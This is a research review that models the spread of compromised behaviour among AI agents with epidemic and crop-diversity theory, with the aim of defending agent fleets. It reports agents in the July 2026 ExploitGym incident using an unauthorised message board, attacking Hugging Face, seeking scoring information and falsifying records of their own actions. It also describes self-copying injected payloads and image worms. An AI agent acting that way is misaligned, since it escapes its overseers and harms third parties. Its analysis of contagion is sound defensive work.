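In the vaccination models, the chance that a contact transmits the infection depends only on how well protected the infected and exposed people are, not on whether they are related. If agents mislead members of their own model family more easily than they mislead other agents, homophily can raise R even when every family is equally well protected.

Suppose two equally large families are both 60 per cent protected, so that status homophily is 0 at any level of family homophily, h. Each agent makes eight contacts, and an unprotected recipient adopts the behaviour with probability 0.4 from an agent in its own family and 0.1 from an agent in the other. If contacts are random, R = 8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.8, where 0.4 is the unprotected share and 0.25 is the average adoption probability. At h = 0.8, nine in ten contacts are within the family, so the average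 adoption probability rises to 0.37 and R to 1.18. The vaccination formula would give 0.8 in both cases.

The vaccination model's assumption is a reasonable starting point for attacks written in plain language, since the size of any family advantage for ordinary messages is unknown. It is much less suitable for training on another model's outputs.

### Updates that reach a whole family

People get vaccines one at a time, but a developer can change every agent that uses its latest model in a single release. This raises coverage quickly, but it also divides protected agents from unprotected ones exactly by model family, the pattern in which family homophily does the most harm.

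With R0 = 2 and a family homophily of 0.5, if a developer patches the family that makes up 60 per cent of the population, R falls to 1.4 and the unpatched agents can still sustain an outbreak. If operators instead protect the same number of agents by covering 60 per cent of every family, R falls to 0.8.

Weak protection for the remaining agents can be enough to bring R below 1. In the example with the patched family, a measure that stopped only 30 per cent of attempts on the unpatched family would reduce R from 1.4 to 0.98. Burgio and colleagues prove more generally that when people mix preferentially, but not exclusively, with others of the same vaccination status, a less effective vaccine with wide coverage lowers R more than a more effective one with narrow coverage, if coverage multiplied by efficacy is the same. For R0 = 1.5 and h = 0.5, a vaccine that is 60 per cent effective and reaches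 80 per cent of people gives an R of 0.98 in their model. With the two percentages swapped, R is 1.08. Under random mixing, both would give 0.78.

A single release can also remove protection from a whole family, for example if a new version follows instructions in shared files more readily. Vaccination programmes have no close equivalent, because people's immunity usually fades at different times. The formulas still describe the population before and after an update, as long as the outbreak is slow compared with the release. If an outbreak doubles every hour and a patch takes a day to arrive, the ability to stop the agents' messages may matter more than the patch.

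### Recovery without immunity

Hiraoka et al. and Burgio et al. both assume that people who recover are immune, but an agent can be compromised again after a reset. This difference doesn't affect the threshold for a small outbreak, because few agents have recovered at that stage, but it has a large effect on later spread. *AgentWorm* projects that about 95 per cent of agents on its most resistant model would be compromised at any one time if clean-up reached 5 per cent of compromised agents per cycle.

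*Homophily and infections* (Bizzarri, Panebianco and Pin, 2023) studies vaccination homophily in an SIS model, where recovery gives no immunity. The model has two groups with different vaccination rates and a fully effective vaccine. If the disease is endemic at every level of homophily, total infection rises with homophily when homophily is low and falls when it is high. The result depends only on the groups having different shares of susceptible people, whether or not the difference comes from a vaccine.

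The earlier vaccine example follows the same pattern. With R0 = 3, 80 per cent coverage and a vaccine that works fully for three quarters of recipients, an SIS outbreak would keep about 7 per cent of the population infected under random mixing, 15 per cent at h = 0.62 and 13 per cent with complete separation. The peak at intermediate h in the vaccination results therefore doesn't depend on lasting immunity.

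An established outbreak may be harder to remove than the threshold suggests. *Population heterogeneity in vaccine coverage impacts epidemic thresholds and bifurcation dynamics* found that unequal coverage between groups can produce a backward bifurcation, in which a disease that is already widespread can persist even when R is below 1, although a few new cases would die out. The result comes from a particular model of endemic disease and nobody has shown it in agents, but it is a reason to check that an outbreak has ended after R falls below 1.

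The protection may also be temporary because, unlike a vaccine's, it depends on a warning in a text file. Someone might omit the warning when restoring the agent, or a compromised agent with permission to edit its own instructions might delete it. The vaccination models fit best when the agent can't change the file and every restart reloads it.

### Messages that change as they pass

Biological pathogens mutate, but an agent may completely rewrite a message before passing it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through chains of ten agents and compared how well each idea spread with how much of its original content survived. In some chains, the idea kept spreading just as easily while less and less of its original content survived.

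One payload began as a claim that agents depended on American technology and therefore on American dominance, but later agents passed on a note about their dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. A campaign for AI rights turned into a practice of treating the next agent kindly. The messages changed partly because they mixed with the agents' default instructions and partly because agents retold them in a form they found more acceptable.

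These changes can defeat a defence that recognises particular words, much as a new strain of influenza can escape an old vaccine. They can also make an outbreak less harmful. A security team that counts only agents advocating the original idea may conclude that the outbreak has ended while a changed version is still spreading. Counting every altered file may lead the team to overestimate the danger.

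Some payloads avoided the problem by including instructions to copy them word for word. This worked well with Gemini 3 Flash, which often replaced its standing instructions with the payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this less readily, so the payloads that lasted among Haiku agents travelled in separate files. A version adapted to one family may therefore spread less well in another. Vaccination models with a single fixed pathogen leave this out, though epidemiologists can add strains, each with its own next-generation matrix. For agents, an analyst would also need to know how often one version turns into another, which no experiment has yet measured between families.

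### Contacts that respond to the outbreak

Treating h as fixed means assuming that agents keep the same contact pattern during an outbreak. A company might instead redirect work away from a family that has started to fail. This protects the other families, but it can worsen the outbreak among the agents that remain connected.

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the fleet's agents have a perfect patch and R0 is 2. With random mixing, R is 0.8, so no large outbreak is possible. If the company responds to the first cases by making the unpatched agents work only with each other, and they exchange as many messages as before, R rises to 2. An outbreak could then compromise about 80 per cent of them, or 32 per cent of the whole fleet. To make the separation safe, the company would have to cut the unpatched agents' messages by more than half.

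Wu and colleagues recommend suspending outgoing messages from affected agents, revoking permission for their pending actions, and isolating or resetting them. These steps reduce the number of harmful contacts instead of moving them to other partners. The researchers did not test how well the steps work, and they advise operators to measure the lost collaboration and false alarms as well as the harm prevented.

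Human contact also changes during epidemics. Burgio and colleagues point out that rules requiring proof of vaccination in restaurants and workplaces probably reduced mixing between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Contact between agents differs mainly in how fast it can change, because software can reroute work within seconds.

People may also change their minds about vaccination, and homophily influences the decision. In a second version of their model, Bizzarri and colleagues let people choose whether to get a vaccine. If people respond to the risk of infection, more homophily raises vaccination in the reluctant group, which faces more disease, and lowers it in the other group. If they respond to peer pressure, the effects reverse. Companies might behave in either way. If they respond to risk, an attack on one model family could prompt its users to install a patch, while users of other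 families see few incidents and put it off.

A compromised agent can try to change which agents communicate with each other. In experiments with harmful ideas, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash commonly discussed converting or "purging" those that hadn't adopted the idea. One proposed cutting off a silent agent and ignoring anything it sent except an acknowledgement. If agents acted on such plans, compromised agents would increasingly contact each other and be less likely to receive warnings from uncompromised ones. In the vaccination models, infected hosts don't choose their contacts to help the infection spread.

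### Related hosts and mixed crops

Parasites are a closer comparison for attacks that suit a particular model. Many parasites infect some genetic types of host more easily than others, so a parasite that has infected one host is likely to infect that host's relatives. This corresponds to q being higher within model families than across them.

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of that question. Some were experiments in which researchers controlled the diversity of host populations and exposed them to parasites. Others were observational studies that compared diversity and infection in wild populations.

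| Type of study | Number of studies | Result in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | About 50% less parasitism, averaged over experiments |
| Experiments on other hosts | 25 | About 20% less parasitism |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent difference |

The crop estimate is 42 per cent when each study, rather than each experiment, counts equally. Results for individual crops vary widely. Gibson and Nguyen cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which mixing rice varieties halved the damage from rice blast, a fungal disease, and removed the need for fungicide. They also cite an analysis by Huang and colleagues of 11 studies on stem rust in wheat. Mixtures had 28 per cent less rust on average, but some had more rust than a single variety grown alone.

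Crops resemble AI agents in some ways that people do not. Plants of one variety are nearly identical, like agents with the same weights, and a farmer chooses which varieties to plant and where. Breeders have also tested many varieties for resistance, so researchers can combine ones with different weaknesses. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that this knowledge, together with the reliance of crop resistance on a few important genes, helps explain why mixing works better for crops than for other hosts. Companies know much less about which AI models fail together.

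The crop figures estimate the effect of homophily only indirectly. When researchers compare a mixture with the average of its varieties grown separately, they are comparing the same plants in two arrangements, roughly h = 0 and h = 1. If they compare the mixture only with its most susceptible variety, part of the benefit comes from replacing susceptible plants with more resistant ones. Neither comparison covers the middle range of h, where an outbreak can be largest if protection is imperfect. Whether companies should mix models on purpose also depends on costs that field trials do not measure.

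In *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, Paplauskas distinguishes diversity within a population from diversity between populations. In a set of jars of water fleas, for example, each jar might contain several genetic types, or each might contain a single type that differs from jar to jar. Random mixing among agents resembles the first arrangement and strong homophily the second, even if the total number of each type is the same. If an attack works on only one of four equally common families, a quarter of the agents in every mixed team would be susceptible. With single-family teams, one team in four would be entirely susceptible and the rest immune, so the result for any one team would be harder to predict.

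In an experiment by Ganz and Ebert that Gibson and Nguyen describe, host diversity limited infection only when the parasites were also diverse. By analogy, a mixture of model families may offer little protection from a single attack that works on all of them, and a test with only one attack may not show the general effect of mixing.

A bumblebee colony contains many closely related bees that live together for a long time, which should help a parasite adapt to them. *Sex, horizontal transmission, and multiple hosts prevent local adaptation of Crithidia bombi* attributes the lack of such adaptation in one gut parasite partly to its spread among several host species. A planted message that regularly passes between model families might likewise not adapt to any one of them. Homophily would keep the message within one family for longer and so give it more opportunity to adapt, but only if agents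 rewrite it and the versions that spread best survive.

Company records could mislead in the same way as the surveys of wild populations. Parasites can make a population more diverse by killing the most common types, so heavily infected populations may be the more diverse ones. Similarly, companies that have suffered an attack may buy models from a second developer. A survey could then find more incidents at companies with several model families, even if mixing the families had reduced the harm at every one of them.

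## Telling contagion from shared failure

Incident records can also suggest an outbreak where none took place. Suppose ten agents on the same model approve the same fraudulent invoice in one afternoon, and most of them have exchanged messages. One may have misled the others, but agents with identical weights tend to make the same mistakes, so all ten could have misread the invoice independently. That would be a common-cause failure, in which agents fail alike because they share weights or inputs, not because they influenced each other. Cutting the links between agents would stop contagion but would not prevent common-cause failures.

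### Why linked agents behave alike

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. They may instead have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, met at a thrill-seeking club, or love roller coasters, which reflects a hidden taste for risk. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Restraining Joey would help Ian only if Joey had inspired or infected him.

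When two connected agents both misbehave, one may have persuaded the other. A routing rule may instead have paired them because they run on the same model, which also makes them fail alike. They may also have opened the same tainted file. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for cases where people with a social tie also share surroundings that affect them both. Agents on one team often share a folder and a set of instructions, so this kind of confounding is likely to be common among them.

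### The causal diagram

Shalizi and Thomas draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For two agents, a sender and a recipient, an arrow runs from each agent's hidden traits, such as a weakness for a certain kind of instruction, to its own behaviour. Arrows also run from both agents' traits to the link between them, because similar agents are more likely to be linked. Contagion is an arrow from the sender's behaviour yesterday to the recipient's behaviour today, and it can exist only where there is a link.

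When an analyst studies linked pairs of agents to measure contagion, the sender's past behaviour predicts the recipient's present behaviour even if there is no contagion. The sender's behaviour yesterday is a clue to its traits. Because the agents are linked, the recipient probably has similar traits, and those traits affect what it does today.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot separate contagion from shared failure without strong further assumptions, however much data there is. Adjusting for the recipient's past behaviour does not help, nor does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

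An analyst can measure contagion if they can observe either all the traits that affect behaviour or all the traits that affect who is linked to whom. This is rarely possible with people, but a company may know exactly how its software assigns work to agents. If the assignment depends only on model version and job type, the analyst can compare agents that match on both. The analyst would still have to account for shared files, and the method fails if agents choose partners for reasons nobody records.

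The direction of a link does not reliably distinguish contagion from shared failure. In a study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler looked at friendships that only one person had named. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. About 77 per cent of 5,000 simulations showed the asymmetry that real influence would produce, compared with the half or so expected by chance. The false signal arose because people preferred to name friends near the middle of the range on a hidden trait. Agents could produce a similar pattern if coordinators send most of the messages and differ systematically from the agents that receive them.

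### An apparent outbreak with no transmission

Suppose families A and B have 1,000 agents each, and every agent processes the same confusing form each day and resets each night. An agent in A misreads the form with probability 0.4, and an agent in B with probability 0.04, regardless of what other agents do. Each agent also receives one message a day. With h = 0.8, 90 per cent of messages stay within a family, but the messages have no effect.

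An investigator checks whether agents that failed on Monday sent messages to agents that failed on Tuesday. The table gives the expected result per 1,000 messages.

| Direction | Messages | Sender failed on Monday | Recipient then failed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 450 | 180 | 72 |
| A to B | 50 | 20 | 0.8 |
| B to A | 50 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B to B | 450 | 18 | 0.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 74.3 |

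Recipients fail after 34 per cent of messages from failed senders (74.3 out of 220) and after 19 per cent of messages from other senders. Failure seems to pass in 37 per cent of contacts within a family and 7 per cent across families. These figures are close to the adoption probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 in the four-family example, although here no agent has misled another.

Analysing each family separately reveals the error, because agents in A fail 40 per cent of the time whatever their sender did, and M, the ratio that measures whether agents of the same family mislead each other more easily, is 1. Another check, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, compares the sender with a similar individual who could not have influenced the recipient. In this example, an agent from the sender's family with no link to the recipient would predict the recipient's failure as well as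 the sender does.

Shared files can invalidate the comparison by family. Suppose only half the teams have the form in their folders, and it stays there on both days. Agents in A that read it fail 80 per cent of the time, agents in B that read it fail 8 per cent of the time, and agents that don't read it never fail. The overall failure rates are still 40 per cent in A and 4 per cent in B. Suppose also that agents in the same family exchange messages only with teammates, who use the same folder, while agents in different families use unrelated folders.

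An agent in A now fails 80 per cent of the time after a message from a teammate that failed, and 13 per cent of the time after a message from one that didn't. The apparent value of M is (0.8 × 0.08)/(0.04 × 0.4) = 4, which looks like a strong family advantage. To check whether shared files explain this result, the investigator would need to know which files each agent had read as well as which model it ran on.

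### Copying that looks like a family weakness

Contagion can also be mistaken for a weakness in one family. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of two types of people who mostly knew others of their own type. A coin flip decided each person's initial choice. At each step, one person copied a random neighbour's choice or, very occasionally, did the opposite. Type had no direct effect on anyone's choice.

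After 3,000 steps, one choice had become clearly associated with one type. In one run, the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. In a similar network without homophily, the deviations were much smaller.

An operator may find most of its incidents in one model family even if that family is no easier to mislead than others. The behaviour may have started there and stayed because the family's agents mostly contact each other. In that case, replacing the model would not prevent the same thing from happening in another family. Testing each model with no contact between agents would show whether the family is easier to mislead.

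### OpenAI's agents and the July message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board on a service they shared. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

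Common inputs explain much of why agents sought help. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's technical report found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Contact between agents cannot have caused the difficulty, because the tasks were hard before any agent read a message.

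The agents also shared training. OpenAI found that some of its models, including the research model behind most of the attack, had learned to use improvised communication channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. On 6 July, the company replaced the service that agents had been using, which erased the messages on it. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages on the replacement. Because the old messages were gone, the agents could not have got the idea from them, but it could have come from what they learned in training.

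Some agents had the same idea independently. Wijk and colleagues found that one group had started a message board about five hours before another agent, unaware of it, started the one that became popular. At least two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second invention, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and adopted the idea. The founder of the popular board mistakenly believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own messages had prompted them.

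The best evidence of contagion comes from the attack. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and posted it on the board. The proportion of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Their tasks and weights had not changed, so the messages are the most likely explanation for most of the rise.

Many of these agents were already looking for a way to cheat. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak and classified 97 as wanting information about how the test would be scored, 25 as mentioning an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are right, the board mainly gave agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had. The figure of over 90 per cent is therefore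 a poor estimate of q for agents doing ordinary work they can finish.

Independent discovery and contagion can also combine. At least three agents had apparently falsified the record of their own actions before another agent published an easy-to-use method. About 7 per cent of the agents in the transcripts eventually succeeded in falsifying their records.

The investigation's transcripts cover only agents that found the board, so they can't show how many agents with impossible tasks would have attacked Hugging Face without finding it. OpenAI could compare these agents with the thousands of others in the test, but the ones that found the board may have been the most persistent. A better method would be to restore an agent to the moment before it read the board and rerun it many times, with and without the messages. However, the investigators could not query the research model, and OpenAI later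 said it had stopped running the model.

The incident does not show homophily either. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can compare that split with random mixing without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Both models come from OpenAI. The company had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, so that model may have been more likely to use a message board regardless of which other agents were using it.

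### The public wiki

In another incident, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how agents traded answers on a timed test and how volunteers found more sites where agents had gathered.

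The software developer Simon Willison also inferred from the agents' messages that their tasks had a time limit. This shared time limit would give every agent a reason to seek help, while exchanging answers could let one agent influence another. The additional sites may mean that agents told each other where to go, or that copies of the same model repeatedly had the same idea.

Wu and colleagues caution that agents' convergence on a shared board does not by itself show whether the cause was hidden channels, common inputs, independent discovery or information already on the public web. For the July incident, transcripts help to separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues also cite a reconstruction of the wiki activity, but it relies on the site's revision history, which records what agents posted and not what they had read beforehand.

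### Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues found attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but none were very successful. The absence of an outbreak is also hard to interpret, because agents may have rejected the ideas or too few may have read them.

An idea can also persuade its first readers but spread no further. In one version of their coding experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the agent with the planted idea message all its teammates. In another, it could message only one teammate, which could then contact the rest. Ideas developed for the first version usually failed to spread beyond that one teammate in the second. A test that measured only how often direct recipients adopted an idea would have missed this weakness.

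If an idea did appear to spread on Moltbook, shared causes could explain it. For example, news about a new trading tool could lead many agents to mention it on the same day. A count of mentions, such as the one Zerhoudi and colleagues used, would not distinguish this from agents copying each other. An analyst who did not know which models the accounts ran on would also have to guess each account's model family from its writing.

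Arbitrary details would better distinguish contagion from shared failure. If one agent misspells the name of a tool in an unusual way and only agents that read its post repeat the misspelling, they are unlikely to have produced it independently. Researchers could trace which agent influenced which by adding such details to harmless messages, using a different one for each starting agent.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

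A decisive experiment would repeat the proposed test of two unrelated models with whole populations instead of pairs of agents. Researchers could form populations of 40 agents, with all on model A, all on model B, or half on each. Software would choose every recipient at random, except for a set preference for the sender's own family in the mixed populations (h = 0, 0.5 or 0.9).

Every agent would send the same number of messages and have the same instructions, tools and tasks. The software would choose the recipients, so no hidden trait could influence the links. In Shalizi and Thomas's diagram, this would remove every arrow from traits to links except the one from family, whose effect the researchers would control and record.

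The software would also choose at random which agent begins with a harmless false claim, and no other agent could read the original text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes a similar distinction by not counting an agent that reads the original planted file as infected by another agent. The researchers would run each population under several conditions:

| Messages between agents | Misleading file in every folder | What the condition measures |
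|---|---|---|
| None | No | Spontaneous failure |
| None | Yes | Common-cause failure |
| Inert: same number and length, no false claim | No | Effect of contact itself |
| One agent starts with the false claim | No | Contagion |
| One agent starts with the false claim | Yes | Contagion and common cause together |

The misleading file would support the same false claim, so the researchers could count the same mistake in every condition. The condition with both the file and the message would show whether sharing the file makes agents more receptive to the message. Inert messages are necessary because receiving many messages might distract agents and increase their mistakes, even if none mention the claim.

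The unconnected agents must really be unconnected, so the researchers should test for hidden channels before each run, as Wu and colleagues did with their markers.

An agent that adopts the claim after contact with a compromised agent might have made the same mistake anyway. Let u be the failure rate with inert messages and p the rate after one contact with a compromised agent. If the two causes act independently, an agent escapes both with probability (1 − u)(1 − q), so

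q = (p − u) / (1 − u)

For example, if u is 0.10 and p is 0.37, then q is (0.37 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.30. The researchers would estimate q for A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B, using a separate u for each recipient's model, and then calculate M. They should count an agent as compromised only if a protected log shows that it acted on the claim and passed it on. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, they should record timeouts separately rather than as resistance.

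If more failures occur in runs with the false claim than in runs with inert messages, that would be evidence of contagion. Measuring the effect of homophily requires a separate comparison between mixed populations with different values of h. If the outbreak grows faster as h rises, M would help to distinguish a family advantage from one family being easier to mislead or more persuasive. Because labels alone can change how agents treat each other, the main runs should hide family names, and another set should assign true or false labels at random.

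The number of populations matters more than the number of agents. Agents in one population influence each other, so their outcomes are not independent. If outcomes in a population of 40 have a correlation of 0.1, each agent provides only 1/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about a fifth, as much information as an independent one. Twenty such populations contain 800 agents but provide only as much information as about 163 independent agents.

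Finally, the researchers could put the four values of q into the next-generation matrix, predict the early growth at each value of h, and check the predictions against new populations. Slower growth than predicted could mean that many messages went to agents that were already compromised. Faster growth could mean that hearing the claim from several agents is more persuasive than expected from the single-contact estimates.

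## Would giving neighbouring agents different models slow the spread?

If homophily can speed up an outbreak, an operator might try to slow one by letting agents exchange work only with agents from other families. This disassortative mixing makes h negative. With four equal families, h = (0 − 0.25)/0.75 = −1/3. If d = 5, q_within = 0.4 and q_cross = 0.1, every contact transmits the compromise with probability 0.1, so R falls from 0.875 with random partners to 0.5. The expected total number of cases, including the first, falls from 8 to 2.

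Most of the benefit comes from having several model families. If all the agents ran on one model, R would be 5 × 0.4 = 2. Using four families with random partners lowers R by 1.125, and keeping agents of the same family apart lowers it by another 0.375. With ten equal families, random partners already give an R of 0.65, so keeping same-family agents apart could lower it by only 0.15.

### The case against software monoculture

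Computer security researchers had a similar debate about operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a danger to society. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because their next target was predictable. The trade association that published the report had raised the same concern during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

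Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A spare server protects a company against a random breakdown of the first, but not against a worm that can infect both. Similarly, a second agent that checks invoices adds little protection if it runs on the same model and accepts the same false claim.

O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, took the available software as given and asked where to put it. They treated each package as a colour and tried to give neighbouring computers different colours, using a network drawn from their university's email logs. Jackson (2017), in a doctoral thesis on software diversity, describes the four methods they compared:

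| Method | How a computer gets its software |
|---|---|
| Random | It picks a package once and keeps it |
| Updating | It checks its neighbours from time to time and changes if many use the same package |
| Swapping | Pairs of computers exchange packages |
| Hybrid | It combines updating and swapping |

The hybrid method separated the colours best. It was also the most robust when malicious computers lied about their colour or proposed false swaps to push others towards a vulnerable package, because the attacker could not predict a target's next method. Agents could lie about their models in the same way, so an operator should assign models from its own records.

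A second study, *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2005), measured how infectious a virus had to be to persist on two other networks. Placing different software packages at random raised that threshold, and placing them with an algorithm raised it further. The two methods rank the same way in the four-family example.

### Objections to the method

Colouring tends to require knowledge of every link, according to Jackson's thesis, and it is poorly suited to networks whose links keep changing and to owners who want to choose their own software. A company that runs its own agents can overcome some of these problems because it has the message logs and decides which models to use. But agent teams often form for a single job, so a rule for choosing the next recipient may be more practical than a fixed assignment of models. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient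 Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach for computers by removing risky links and adding others.

Whether an operator can give neighbouring agents different models depends on which agents message each other. In a chain, where each agent hands work to the next, alternating two model families is enough. But if twelve agents, three from each of four families, all message each other, each agent has two partners from its own family among its eleven, wherever the operator places the models.

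Cowan (2003), in a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, objected that diversity works better against accidents than against attackers. An attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, but the defender also pays about twice as much to run them. Whether diversity is worthwhile depends on the attacker's goal, because it makes it easier to compromise at least one agent but harder to compromise all of them. If each of four model families has an independent 20 per cent chance of being vulnerable to a given attack, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 59 per cent, but the chance that all four are is only 0.16 per cent.

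Different products can also have the same flaw. Jackson's thesis describes a study of 11 operating systems over 15 years. One vulnerability affected nine of them because it came from the design of a common internet protocol. Such cases were unusual, and the study still found diversity useful. Diversity may protect language models less, because models in every family have trouble distinguishing an instruction from a passage that looks like one.

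*Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* therefore uses a placement method that accounts for vulnerabilities shared between products. The equivalent for agents would be to choose the arrangement that makes the largest eigenvalue of K as small as possible. Counting links between models of the same brand could miss pairs such as text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, which have different developers but nearly always make the same mistakes.

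Separate owners may not diversify enough even when it is in their interest. *Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) analyses a game in which two computers share a vulnerability and each owner can stay or switch to the same alternative. If sharing costs c₂ and switching costs a smaller amount c_w, there is an equilibrium in which each owner stays with probability (c₂ + c_w)/(2c₂). When switching costs half as much as sharing, this probability is 75 per cent, and the two computers end up with the same software 62.5 per cent of the time. One company that assigns all the models can avoid this problem, but separate companies whose agents deal with each other would have to coordinate to do so.

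### Behaviour that crosses easily

The benefit of separating agents from the same model family depends on how much more easily they mislead each other than they mislead agents from other families. With four families of equal size, removing all same-family contact lowers R by a fraction (r − 1)/(r + 3), where r is q_within divided by q_cross.

| Ratio r | Where the ratio comes from | Fall in R |
|---|---|---|
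| 1 | No family advantage | 0% |
| 1.33 | Liu's average shifts in preference | 8% |
| 4 | The four-family example | 43% |
| 20 | Roughly the gap between Qwen and Llama students | 83% |

Nobody knows r for ordinary messages. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, inherited work passed readily from Qwen to other families. If agents trust other families more than their own, giving neighbours different models would speed the spread.

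The last row concerns training, so it is a reason to avoid training a model on the outputs of another with the same base. It does not support mixing model families among agents that only exchange messages.

### When a second family makes matters worse

Adding a model family can raise R if its agents are easier to mislead. Suppose a fleet runs entirely on a cautious model with q = 0.1 and d = 5, so R = 0.5. The operator moves half the agents to a second model, which adopts false claims with probability 0.5 from any sender. With random partners, the average q is 0.3, and R rises to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

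Even if agents contact only the other family, compromised behaviour spreads faster than in the original single-model fleet, though more slowly than under random mixing. One case in the cautious family causes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 cases in the other, and each of those causes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in return. Cases therefore grow by a factor of 1.25 every two steps, so R = √1.25, or about 1.12. The danger is realistic, since susceptibility differed sharply between models in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments.

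A colouring rule also ignores which family gets the busiest positions. Take two equal families with adoption probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, where agents in one family make and receive eight contacts each and those in the other two. If partners are otherwise random, R is 0.44 when the cautious family has the busy positions:

R = 0.8 × 8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.44

The 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of all contacts that go to each family. If the positions are reversed, R is 1.94, even though the number of contacts and the mix of models stay the same. An operator that can run only a few agents on its most resistant model should probably make them the coordinators.

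### Mixed models in the Cowpox experiments

*Cowpox* includes one of the few experiments on an attack spreading through a mixed population of models. Its agents chat in random pairs and keep albums of images. During a chat, a retrieval program picks an image from one agent's album, and that agent sends it to its partner with a question. The attacker alters an image so that the program keeps picking it and the model responds to it with harmful text. The image then enters the partner's album, and the partner can pass it on in later chats.

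In one test, the researchers randomly assigned each agent a model, LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, and a retrieval encoder, CLIP or DINO V2. The encoder matches images to the conversation. The attack spread less well than when every agent had the same model and encoder. The cure, an image that displaces the malicious one, worked almost as well as before. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the cure has to suit only the encoder.

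This result fits the idea that diversity hinders an attack tailored to one system, but it doesn't test whether neighbours should differ. Agents had random models and random partners, so h was about zero. The experiment also changed the models and the encoders together, so the encoders could account for much of the effect. An image with carefully altered pixels also depends much more on a model's details than a false sentence about an invoice does.

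InstructBLIP might also be harder to attack. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran a similar attack on four models, one at a time. Without a defence, it eventually reached every agent in each population, which would suggest that InstructBLIP is vulnerable too. However, their table gives identical infection figures for InstructBLIP and InternVL2 in every column, so one set may be a copying error.

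### How many links accuracy requires

Operators connect agents partly so that the agents can correct each other, which limits how many links operators can remove. Niu and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to keep a network accurate enough and also contain the spread. In their model, links run both ways and each carries a fixed exposure τ, so R is qτ times the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. That eigenvalue is at least the average number of links per agent, so if every agent needs k* links to be accurate enough, R can't be lower than qτk*.

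When each agent has the same number of links, k, both requirements hold only if

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

In their 32-agent benchmark, 16 neighbours raise each agent's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent. With τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on q:

| q | Links per agent that keep R below 1 | Links that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number up to the maximum of 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
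| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

The two requirements cannot both be met once q reaches about 0.52, unless each sender has a fixed budget to divide among its links.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that shared model errors could change the figure of 16 neighbours, and a simple extension shows by how much. Suppose all agents give the same answer on a share c of questions, with that answer right 65 per cent of the time, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two agents' results is then c, and even an unlimited number of votes gives the right answer at most 1 − 0.35c of the time.

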